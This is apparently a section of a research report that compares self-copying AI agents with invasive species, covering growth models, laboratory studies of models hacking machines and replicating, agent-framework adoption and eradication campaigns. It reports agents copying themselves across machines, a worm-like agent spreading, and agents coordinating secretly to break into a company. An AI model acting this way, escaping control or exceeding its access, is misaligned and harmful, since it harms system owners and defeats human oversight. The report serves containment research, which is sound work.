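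Suitable machines, stolen credentials and money are also limited. Crawley and Tanaka assume that none of these runs short over the range they model. Scarcity would eventually end the growth, though perhaps only after the agents had done a lot of harm.

Agents might also waste effort by repeating one another's work or waiting for replies. Crawley and Tanaka modelled this in several ways, keeping the other numbers in their example the same. If the useful work grows more slowly than the group (as *N*^0.72), the critical size rises to 1,714. If a bottleneck makes the total work level off, the critical size is about 550, but no population grows if β is below about 0.026. If crowding makes very large groups less productive, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

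The equation describes the average outcome, which can be better than the typical one. With 463 agents and the values in the table, the population grows by 40% after a success, which happens in one interval out of five, and shrinks by 10% in each of the others. After five typical intervals it is about 8% smaller, since 1.4 × 0.9⁴ is about 0.92. The average stays level because a few populations have unusually many successes. With these values, a population would need about 1,900 agents to grow in the typical case, although the gap between 463 and 1,900 would be smaller if the population changed less in each interval.

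Nobody has measured μ or κ for such a population, and there is little evidence on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers unchanged, that range gives a critical size from about 1,800 down to about 90. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.113 and 0.328, which would give a critical size between 45 and 23. Neither test involves starting other agents, and each fit uses three data points.

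Agents can pool their efforts in much larger groups than these. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* describes how thousands of OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board during an internal test in 2026 and together broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident can't be used to estimate β, because it doesn't show how much less a smaller group would have achieved.

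The model is a good reason not to rely on tests of small groups. But the figure of 463 is only an illustration, and a regulator shouldn't use it as a limit.

### What agents have done in laboratories

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, include signing up for a cloud account and passing a simple identity check, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The tests scored each task separately, so they didn't show whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

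A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each target, which had no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused.

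| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own parameters, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

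The copies could sometimes continue the process. When the researchers set copies of Qwen3.5-122B to work on new targets, 9% of runs succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

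Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less alarmed. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. Air and colleagues say they measured whether the models could replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted. But they cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a group of machines.

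Even the lower success rates would be enough for growth if targets were plentiful and nobody intervened. An agent that made one attempt an hour for a week, with a 6% chance of success each time, would produce about ten copies. Growth outside a laboratory would depend heavily on two things the experiment didn't measure: how many machines were both easy to enter and powerful enough to run the model, and how quickly people removed the copies.

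*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that spreads as a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days each time. By the end of a run, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The population grew by its own efforts, but the researchers had supplied the weaknesses, and it could never exceed 33 machines. They also chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, so a real attacker's version could be harder to find.

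In October, Anthropic's researchers looked at much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, so agents can benefit from what their predecessors learned as well as from being numerous.

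Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Agents running on these models would probably spread slowly, doubling in number over days. The hardware alone would slow them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes.

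Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that Anthropic had designed the test to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the agents, which had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a further objection, that the model controlling the experiment ran elsewhere. These are good reasons not to treat four successes in five as a forecast for real devices, and Anthropic's researchers call the result an upper bound. The objections have less force against the worm study, where the controlling model ran on machines the worm had taken over.

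### Copying the files without the model

In all these experiments, agents had to set up a language model on another machine. An OpenClaw agent could skip that step by copying only its identity files and continuing to use a company's model. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax described this possibility in *Personality Self-Replicators* in March 2026 and considered it well within the ability of current models. RepliBench had already included agents that depend on someone else's model, as eggsyntax later acknowledged.

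The essay treats money as a harder problem, because an agent without an owner would eventually need an income. Some people were already experimenting with agents that funded themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrencies. Many failed, and eggsyntax found it hard to tell the successes from hype.

An agent that depends on a model company, a hosting company and a source of money is easier to stop than one that carries its own model. In addition, eggsyntax thinks it is likely to do less harm, because a model able to copy its own parameters would have to be advanced enough to pose a real risk of takeover. But eggsyntax expects agents that copy only their files to appear sooner, because this takes much less skill and natural selection can act on them more easily. The distinction will matter less as open-weight models improve, because an agent could then copy its files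 to a new machine and download a capable model there.

A reader who replied to the essay expected such agents to multiply quickly because copying takes so few resources. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens could give it all to one successor or divide it among 100. Each of the 100 would have only five million tokens to find an income, but one theft or mistake would no longer end the lineage. These agents would not need one another's help, so they would follow Crawley and Tanaka's rule for agents that work alone. Their population would not have to reach a critical size before it could grow. A single agent could be enough if its kind replaced themselves faster than they stopped.

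The same reader warned against removing only some of the agents because, as with antibiotics, the survivors would tend to be those hardest to remove. Agents can edit their own identity files, so their descendants may differ in ways that affect survival. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a riskier variant reproduces faster and becomes common enough to make the whole population unacceptably dangerous. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the mix of agents never changes, so cutting numbers below the critical size is always enough. That may not be enough if the survivors of a partial removal are harder to stop.

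Other readers thought the danger was further off. One said that capable models were expensive to run for long periods, and that an OpenClaw agent kept asking for permission even during ordinary work. This reader doubted that a commercial model would spread itself even if told to, but expected open-weight models to remove that obstacle within six to nine months. GLM-5.2's performance in October suggests that the forecast was roughly right about ability. Another reader argued that agents would struggle to open accounts because websites are good at detecting bots.

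There was also a dispute about whether identity files contain a personality at all, since much of an agent's character comes from its model's training. The *persona self replication experiment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is relevant to this dispute. The experiment took the written description of an "awakened" AI character from Reddit and trained GPT-4o to favour it. It then let the character choose what a successor should learn, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a helper, and used 50 of the resulting conversations to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o and a different model, Llama 3.3.

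In a test of the result, the original model was shown pairs of answers and asked which was its own. When both models had the character's written description, the original chose correctly 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama. With 50 comparisons each, neither result differs reliably from guessing. When the new GPT-4o had no written description, the original chose correctly 98% of the time.

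The written description therefore seems to have carried most of the recognisable character, which supports eggsyntax's focus on text files. But the original was a poor judge. It usually mistook an ordinary GPT-4o with the description and no extra training for itself, choosing correctly only 22% of the time. The character also relied on people for the helper model, the training access and the procedure, and the experiment did not test whether the successors could find or pay for a machine.

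### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

By early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of agents sustaining their numbers outside a laboratory. In October, Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). In March, eggsyntax had estimated a less than 20% chance that self-copying agents would cause serious harm during 2026, while a reader gave even odds that such agents would appear by the end of the year.

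Some people have tried to make it easier for agents to multiply on their own. Moltbunker, the project that prompted eggsyntax's essay, advertised a network on which agents could copy themselves without any company's permission. Eggsyntax called it a probable cryptocurrency scam, and a reader who investigated found no working demonstration. Another project, Automaton, aimed to create self-replicating agents and release them deliberately.

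The lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that none exists. A self-copying agent on a rented server would look much like any other web application that uses a language model, so people might not notice a few dozen. A population that kept growing would be much easier to notice. If ten agents doubled in number every three days, there would be more than ten million after two months.

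## How long does a newcomer stay rare before it spreads?

A population that doubles steadily can seem to stay flat for a long time and then explode, even though its growth rate never changes. Other newcomers do stay rare for years until a change in conditions speeds up their growth. Ecologists call either delay a lag phase. Early counts are enough to forecast steady growth, but not a future change in conditions.

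OpenClaw was obscure for about two months before its sudden rise. For containment, though, it matters more whether a seemingly harmless framework could become much more effective after people have copied it. A better language model could cause this without any change to the framework's code.

### Slow starts and real delays

Suppose ten deer escape from a park. The table shows what happens if their number doubles every three years from the start, and what happens if the doubling begins only after 12 years.

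| Years since escape | Steady doubling | Doubling after a 12-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 |
| 12 | 160 | 10 |
| 18 | 640 | 40 |
| 24 | 2,560 | 160 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 640 |

On a graph tall enough to show 10,240 deer, the first 12 years of steady doubling would look almost flat, because 160 deer would take up less than 2% of the height. This apparent delay is called an inherent lag. In a prolonged lag, as in the right-hand column, growth is slower than steady doubling at first and then speeds up. The two are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so steady growth makes a straight line and a prolonged lag makes a bend.

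In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) looked for prolonged lags in the growth of 36 introduced populations of hoofed mammals, such as deer and wild sheep. They calculated how quickly each population could double if nothing held it back, and compared this with how quickly it did. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska grew from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.47 years, close to the predicted 2.40. One population of sika deer in the United States took 7.1 years to double instead of the predicted 2.3.

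By this test, 17 of the 36 populations (47%) had a prolonged lag. That share may be too high, because 28 of the studies gave only two counts, one at the start and one later. Two counts can show that a population grew slowly on average, but not that its growth ever sped up. For example, a sika deer population that doubled every seven years throughout would count as lagging.

### What ends a prolonged lag

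Kelly's team tested rainfall, temperature, competitors, hunting and several other factors, but could not determine which made lags longer. Individual cases are more informative, including two in which a species was already present when its surroundings changed in its favour. Heath banksia, a shrub adapted to fire, stayed scarce in South Africa for more than 40 years until several fires caused a sudden increase. The Eurasian collared dove had a lag of about 200 years after it reached Syria and Turkey in the 16th century. Researchers have linked its later expansion to a changing climate and the spread of human-altered landscapes.

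A newcomer can also be plentiful in one place long before it spreads. Lebouvier, Lambret and colleagues (2020), in *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*, traced the history of a flightless predatory beetle on the Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean. It probably arrived in 1913 in fodder for a shipload of sheep. In 1939 a biologist found more than a thousand beetles around an abandoned farm, but none at the other sites he searched.

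The beetle had reached other parts of the coast by the early 1980s and the islands' research station by 1999. Its expansion then accelerated. Warmer winters probably helped it live in new places, and people very likely carried some beetles to a hut more than 20 kilometres from the nearest known population. The researchers also suspect an Allee effect in the early years, because the females carry few eggs and the young take months to develop, so a beetle in a sparse population might have struggled to find a mate.

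### Why estimates run from five years to 170

Researchers disagree about how long a typical lag lasts, and much of the disagreement is about how it was measured. In an analysis of woody plants brought to Europe, the average time between introduction and first spread was 170 years for trees and 131 years for shrubs. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler, 2009) reports far shorter delays in Hawaii.

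The Hawaiian evidence comes from a valley near Honolulu where the botanist Harold Lyon began planting hundreds of foreign species in 1919 to restore damaged forest. He and his grounds manager searched the valley for escaped seedlings and reported on them every year. Twenty-three of the planted species later became pests. The 21 woody ones took an average of 14 years to start spreading, ranging from 2 to 22, and the two herbs took an average of five. The time needed to mature explains only part of the delay, since most of the woody plants could reproduce within about four years. None of the 23 started to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting.

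Hawaii's climate explains some of the difference. Plants can grow there all year, while many of the species with long lags in Europe came from warmer places and may not have been able to spread until Europe warmed. Lyon also planted next to half-wild land, whereas seeds from a tree in a city garden may have nowhere suitable to grow. But the European figures also depend on floras, the books that list a region's plants, and decades can pass between floras. If a tree escaped in 1850 and the next flora came out in 1890, its recorded lag would be 40 years too long.

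For insects, the delays are closer to the Hawaiian ones. Lebouvier and colleagues cite a mean lag of 11.8 years across 35 non-native species.

Uneven recording can make a population seem to lag when it didn't. Suppose a plant population doubles every decade, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. Botanists record 1% of the plants in the first two decades and, once the species has become a known nuisance, 10% in the next two. Their records would show one, two, 40 and 80 plants. The population only doubled between the second and third decades, but the jump from two to 40 in the records looks like the end of a lag.

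Late detection can make estimates of the lag too short or too long. *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* shows from shells preserved in sediment that a clam had reached the northern Adriatic in the 1970s, about 25 years before anyone noticed it. Counting from the first sighting would leave out those years and make the lag too short. Counting from the actual arrival, but treating the first sighting as the start of the spread, could make it too long.

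The second error may affect the insect figures. The European Food Safety Authority has estimated how long certain pests would go undetected after arriving. Its median estimates include about eight years for the citrus longhorned beetle, 11 for the emerald ash borer and 17 for the Siberian moth. These are close to the average insect lag, so part of that lag may be the time people take to notice an insect.

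Delays in spread have tended to be less mysterious when researchers monitored a population from the beginning. Daehler describes an experiment in which ecologists released insects in groups of different sizes. The smaller groups took longer to reach any given number, but every group grew exponentially from the start. Long delays do occur, as the banksia and the beetle show. But poor records probably explain much of why some reported averages exceed a century, and a successful invader that lands in a suitable place probably starts spreading within a decade or two.

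### The early months of agent frameworks

Records of how software spreads are much better than those for plants, because GitHub stores the date of every star and code change. Willison noted that OpenClaw's first commit was on 25 November 2025. *ASTELD* reports that its star count stayed nearly flat through December and most of January, then began rising sharply on 29 January. The quiet period therefore lasted 65 days.

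OpenClaw's growth in popularity must have sped up, because steady doubling can't account for its star counts. To go from one star to 196,000 by 15 February at a constant rate, it would have had to double its stars about every 4.7 days. It would then have had only about 18,000 by 30 January, yet it gained 60,000 within 72 hours at around that time. The slower early growth was therefore a prolonged lag, though a very short one by biological standards.

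Stars don't measure use, so the lag was in public attention but not necessarily in use. Development was active throughout, with more than 2,000 commits in December. Nobody has published a count of the agents running in those weeks.

OpenClaw spread in a second wave in March, when its web traffic from China rose by 1,436% in a month. Like the beetle at the research station, it had reached a new place with conditions that suited it.

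AutoGPT, released in March 2023, had an even shorter quiet period. The program let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out in a loop. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) analysed the GitHub histories of 15 agent frameworks and found that AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone. (*ASTELD* says it took about six months to reach 100,000, but the monthly data rule that out.) Demonstrations on social media drove the surge, and growth fell sharply within a few months. The agents tended to get stuck in loops that used up their owners' paid credit. Fewer than 35% of the early contributors contributed again within a year.

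Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, is the best candidate for a long software lag. Six months after launch, it ranked tenth by stars among the 15 frameworks, but by month 30 it was second. In its third year, its star count rose from 48,680 to 146,224.

Some of that rise may not be real. Zhang and colleagues flagged 27.7% of Langflow's stars as anomalous, mostly because they came from accounts no more than a few days old. Those stars might have come from automated accounts, or from genuine newcomers who heard of Langflow when IBM announced that it was buying its parent company. Even if all 40,547 flagged stars were fake and all dated from the third year, Langflow would still have gained about 57,000 that year, more than in its first two years combined, so the acceleration in attention seems real. The evidence that use accelerated to match is weak, because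 Langflow has fewer than five code contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain, an older framework.

Few frameworks in this group accelerated late. Most grew fastest early, and by their second anniversary most were growing at less than half their initial rate. But the sample favours projects that were still prominent in early 2026, so it would leave out any framework that had yet to take off. Daehler's list of 23 pests has the same limitation.

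### A better model for an old copy

A plant's surroundings include the climate, the soil and the animals that eat it. The most important part of an agent framework's surroundings is the language model it connects to, which can improve while the framework's code stays the same.

Several benchmarks have tested OpenClaw with different models, and the results vary widely. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which sets tasks on Apple desktop computers, OpenClaw completed 73.7% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.7% with Qwen3VL-32B, a much smaller open-weight model. It didn't work at all with InternVL models, because they couldn't write tool requests in the format it needed. An installation connected to one of them would be useless until its owner switched to a compatible model.

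In *ShellBench* (2026), a more recent test of everyday tasks, OpenClaw's success rate ranged from 37.4% to 63.0% depending on the model. Changing the framework made less difference, as four frameworks using GPT-6 Astra scored between 55.4% and 65.3%. But *WildClawBench* (2026) found that one model's score shifted by 18 points between two frameworks, so an old copy might not get the full benefit of a new model.

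Switching models can be easy. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes an analyst who redirected an existing installation from Anthropic's models to Kimi 2.5 through an intermediary service, which cut the cost by a factor of about 20. A price drop could also end a lag by making it affordable to run agents all day. New add-ons could end one too. The public registry of skills, written instructions that teach an OpenClaw agent new tasks, grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days in spring 2026.

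Models are improving fast. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

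Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. An earlier LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, found the same rate and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the trend continues, in two months a framework saved today could connect to a model that handles tasks 50% longer, and in two years to one that handles tasks 100 times as long. If an agent needed to manage a 100-hour project to support itself without an owner, models starting from 27 hours would reach that point in just under seven months.

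This matters most for agents that start other agents. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, newer models succeeded far more often than older ones. Better models also lower the critical population size in Crawley and Tanaka's equations. A new model becomes available to every connected installation at about the same time, whereas the beetle had to travel to reach better conditions.

### Did a new model set off OpenClaw's rise?

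*OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, an investor's newsletter, credits Claude Opus 4.5 with enabling agents to plan, act and recover from errors without constantly failing. On 4 January 2026, Willison wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like a modest improvement that "tips across an invisible capability line" and opens up much harder programming problems.

The release of Opus 4.5 can't explain why the surge began in late January and not in December. The model came out on 24 November 2025, the day before OpenClaw's first commit, so it was available throughout the quiet period. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* describes a similar delay with Anthropic's own coding agent, which caused great excitement only some weeks after the model's release. Most likely, the model made a useful agent possible, people took a few weeks to find out, and publicity then drove the surge.

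AutoGPT doesn't fit well with the idea that better models revive interest in old frameworks. Its code stayed public through three years of rapid progress, but Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to March 2026, don't report a second surge. O'Reilly asked why OpenClaw had taken off when so many earlier agents hadn't, comparing a new program with an old one that people could still have used. Most users seem to prefer new software designed for new models, so a better model may benefit a framework's successors more than the framework itself.

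That is only partly reassuring for containment. Even if an old framework never becomes popular again, one person with a saved copy and a much better model might be enough to cause trouble. We can't tell from popularity data how often that happens.

### How much a quiet record tells us

Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, mention "sleeper populations", whose effects take a long time to appear. Harmful agent frameworks could be similarly slow to show their effects, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose one framework in ten will eventually cause serious harm. If half of the harmful ones do so within a year, a framework that causes no serious harm in its first year has a 5.3% chance of being harmful, down from 10%. If only a tenth do so within a year, the chance is 9.1%.

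A long period without trouble would be more informative if conditions stayed the same. In Lyon's valley, a species that hadn't spread after 23 years was very unlikely to become a pest in the following decades. But a framework's record depends on the models it ran on. A year without incidents on 2025 models is decent evidence of how the framework behaves with those models, but poor evidence of how it would behave with models that can handle tasks ten times as long.

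An authority that waits for harm to appear also loses the time when action is easiest. Summer Yue's agent deleted her email in February 2026, after OpenClaw's surge had begun, and by mid-March there were about 51,000 forks. An authority that wanted to act while copies were few would have had about nine weeks from the first commit, and less with AutoGPT. It would also have had to single out a hobby project with no record of harm from the many others published that winter.

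Frameworks that are already widespread are past the early period when they were rare, but a new model still has a release date. Before then, its developer can connect the model to the frameworks people already have and test what they become capable of.

---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out Robeck et al. (2024) and the UC Davis release about it, although I was briefed to include them. The researcher asked whether the "not to be used" restriction on the eScholarship lead also applies to that paper, and I can't tell from the material I was given. If the paper can be used, its findings belong under "Slow starts and real delays" and "What ends a prolonged lag". The METR (November 2026) figures come from the state-of-AI summary because the researcher couldn't find the original report.

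## When does eradication succeed?

About half of the recorded campaigns to eradicate foreign weeds, plant diseases and invertebrates have succeeded. Eradication is most likely to work on small infestations that are easy to find and seal off. Long-lived seed makes it much harder, because weeds can sprout again in a field that has looked clean for years. A saved copy of an agent framework poses a worse version of the same problem. Running agents are easier to remove, at least from a limited area such as one company's network.

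### Five conditions

Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, a collection of papers on removing invasive species, set out the conditions that specialists generally accept. People have to plan the campaign properly and commit to finishing it. Their method has to threaten the whole population and remove individuals faster than they reproduce, and nothing may come back in. Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, add the ability to detect the species, along with legal authority, money and political support. Apart from planning, which serves all the rest, the two lists come down to five conditions:

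1. Removal outpaces reproduction, however large or small the population is.
2. No new individuals get in.
3. The method can reach every individual.
4. Searchers can find the survivors when few are left.
5. Money and authority last until the end.

The first condition often fails when a campaign seems nearly finished. Suppose a herd of goats on an island grows by 30% a year. When there are 1,000 goats, hunters shoot 400 in a year, and the remaining 600 grow to 780. Once only 20 are left, hidden in the gullies, the same hunters find and shoot only four in a year, and the other 16 grow to 21. The herd could stay at about that size for as long as the hunt continued.

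By October 2000, a campaign on the Pacific island of Nauru had eradicated the oriental fruit fly, the melon fly and the Pacific fruit fly, but not the mango fly. Workers put out blocks soaked in insecticide and a scent that attracts males, and sprayed poisoned bait. The mango fly was harder to eradicate, partly because some males may mate before they start responding to the scent, and so before the blocks can kill them. Even so, by April 2000 each trap was catching only about one mango fly every 40 days. Then local commitment weakened, workers spread the blocks and bait less thoroughly, and mango fly numbers rose again.

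Opposition can stop a campaign much earlier. In Italy, animal ethicists prevented the removal of a small new population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout expect that years of control work will kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have.

Better tools can make a condition for eradication achievable. By the early 2000s, teams in New Zealand were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first islands cleared there some 40 years earlier.

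### What the records show

*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) examined 136 campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases. Of four conditions commonly believed to help a campaign succeed, only a small infestation had a statistically significant effect. The other three were a quick start, an island location, and authorities who already knew the species and had a plan for it. Overall, 49% of the campaigns succeeded, compared with 32% of those that covered a whole country or, in North America, a whole state or province.

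Speed may still matter. The authorities started within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow ones for comparison. A written plan may also matter less than whether anyone carries it out, which the researchers couldn't measure. Small populations might be easier to eradicate partly because of Allee effects, but the researchers cite unpublished evidence that strong ones are rare in many groups of animals.

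Speed did matter in a larger analysis of 173 campaigns, of which 88 (50.9%) succeeded. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) repeatedly split the campaigns into the two groups whose success rates differed most. Campaigns that began within about four years of the species' arrival or detection were likely to succeed, and later ones were unlikely to. The success rate was 66.7% for infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) and 32.5% for larger ones. Among the larger infestations, the rate was 46.6% if work started within 11 months and 15.2% otherwise.

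Confining the infestation also helped. Nearly 90% of campaigns succeeded when the infestation was below the size threshold and the authorities banned moving material that might carry the pest. In greenhouses, 91.7% of campaigns succeeded.

Large infestations are harder to eradicate, but there is no reason to think that the odds of success change abruptly at the threshold of 4,905 hectares. The records gave no area for 73 of the 173 campaigns. When the researchers tested the rules that included this threshold on campaigns they had held back, the rules predicted about two-thirds of the outcomes correctly, compared with half for guessing.

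Tobin and colleagues compiled the largest collection of eradication programmes, covering 672 against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries from 1890 to 2010. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78%) succeeded. Each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5). For example, if a programme covering one square kilometre had an 80% chance of success, one covering 1,000 would have about a 65% chance.

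How easily people could detect the species mattered far more. The odds of success were 8.1 times higher (interval 3.9 to 16.6) for species that are easy to detect, usually because a sensitive trap exists for them, than for species that are hard to detect. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of success to 89%. About 87% of programmes against flies and 86% of those against moths and butterflies succeeded, but only 59% of those against beetles did. Insects that feed inside wood, where nobody can see them, had the worst record.

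The clearest figures on weed eradication by infestation size come from California. Rejmánek and Pitcairn, in Veitch and Clout's collection, report on 53 infestations of 18 species that the state tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

| Size of infestation | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 43% |
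| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that professionals can usually eradicate a weed infestation smaller than one hectare, but are very unlikely to eradicate one larger than 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. In each of the three largest successes, the weeds were scattered over more than 100 hectares, but less than one hectare needed treatment. A company would face a similar task if it had to find and remove five unwanted agents scattered among 10,000 laptops.

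### How far to trust the success rates

The overall success rates differ partly because the researchers treated unfinished campaigns differently.

| Study | Campaigns | Share successful | Unfinished campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluess and colleagues, on four common beliefs | 136 | 49% | Counted as failures |
| Pluess and colleagues, on size and speed | 173 | 51% | Counted as failures |
| Tobin and colleagues | 672 | 78% | Left out |
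| Rejmánek and Pitcairn | 53 | 45% | Listed as ongoing |

Tobin's team left out 167 programmes that were in progress or had an unknown outcome. Counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate from 78% to 59%. The collection also includes many programmes against the same few pests, including 73 against the gypsy moth, for which good traps exist.

Some failures go unrecorded, and Tobin and colleagues accept that authorities are reluctant to publicise them. If the team had missed as many failures as it found, the true success rate would be 64%. The biologist Daniel Simberloff has argued instead that successes often go unnoticed while failures get the publicity, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

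Authorities also rarely try to eradicate something when the effort looks hopeless, so these figures cover targets that someone thought were worth attempting. With about 88,000 forks, OpenClaw would probably not have been one of them.

Success also depends on the type of species. Pluess and colleagues cite a database in which 784 attempts to remove vertebrates from islands succeeded and 88 failed, a success rate of 90%. On the Galápagos Islands, only 13% of projects to eradicate weeds succeeded; weeds, unlike goats and rats, can leave seeds in the soil.

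### Mussels in a marina

In March 1999, divers found the black-striped mussel in Cullen Bay Marina in Darwin, northern Australia, at densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. They had surveyed the marina less than a year earlier and found none. The mussel is a close relative of the zebra mussel, which does expensive damage to water systems in the United States. Bax, Hayes and colleagues describe the case in Veitch and Clout's collection.

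Darwin's tides can rise and fall by eight metres, so double lock gates separate its marinas from the sea. Within five days of the discovery, the Northern Territory government had changed its fisheries law and quarantined three marinas. Over two weeks, crews added 187 tonnes of liquid bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate to the water. Many mussels survived the bleach, but three days after the copper went into Cullen Bay, every mussel in the test cages was dead.

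The mussels could still escape on boats. Marina staff had recorded each vessel that passed through the gates, so officials could trace the 197 that had already left. Fifty-seven of these were fishing boats about to mix with a much larger fleet. The fisheries authority told the fleet to stay at sea until divers had inspected all 57.

On 12 April, divers found no live mussels at the monitoring sites in Cullen Bay. Four days later, live ones turned up on a boat that had left the marina. Another search found two live mussels among several hundred thousand dead ones, and crews treated those spots again. The marinas reopened on 23 April. After 12 months of monitoring turned up no more, the authorities considered the mussel eradicated.

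The campaign met all five conditions, but it depended on the marina gates. Bax and colleagues considered ways to smother, heat or poison mussels outside a closed marina and concluded that none would work on a scattered population in open water. They attribute the campaign's success to luck as well as speed.

### A weed that waited underground

Branched broomrape is a parasitic weed that lives on the roots of other plants. It spends most of its life underground, flowers briefly in spring and sheds seeds as fine as dust. Panetta, Cacho and colleagues describe how its Australian invasion began in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*. After it was found in South Australia in 1992, the authorities fumigated the site and eradicated that infestation, but 22 more turned up within 15 kilometres over the next seven years.

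A national eradication programme followed. *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program*, a history from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA), puts the programme's cost at about A$42 million. Teams searched roughly 350,000 hectares every spring and found more broomrape each year. By the end, they had found it in 824 paddocks on 294 properties.

The National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape's *Transition to Management Plan for Branched Broomrape* (2012) notes that four independent reviews between 2003 and 2008 judged eradication of the weed feasible. A fifth, in 2011, concluded that it wasn't feasible with the money available, and the government switched to containment.

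The programme was good at getting rid of visible plants. Between 1999 and 2008, about 70% of the infestations with visible broomrape in one year had none the next. Panetta and colleagues fitted a curve to the records and estimated that broomrape reappeared in about 20% of infestations in their first clean year and nearly 5% of those in their fifth. By 2008, 78% of the infested area had been clear for at least a year, but Panetta's team calculated that eradication would take at least another 22 years, and 62 years if the programme continued to perform as it had.

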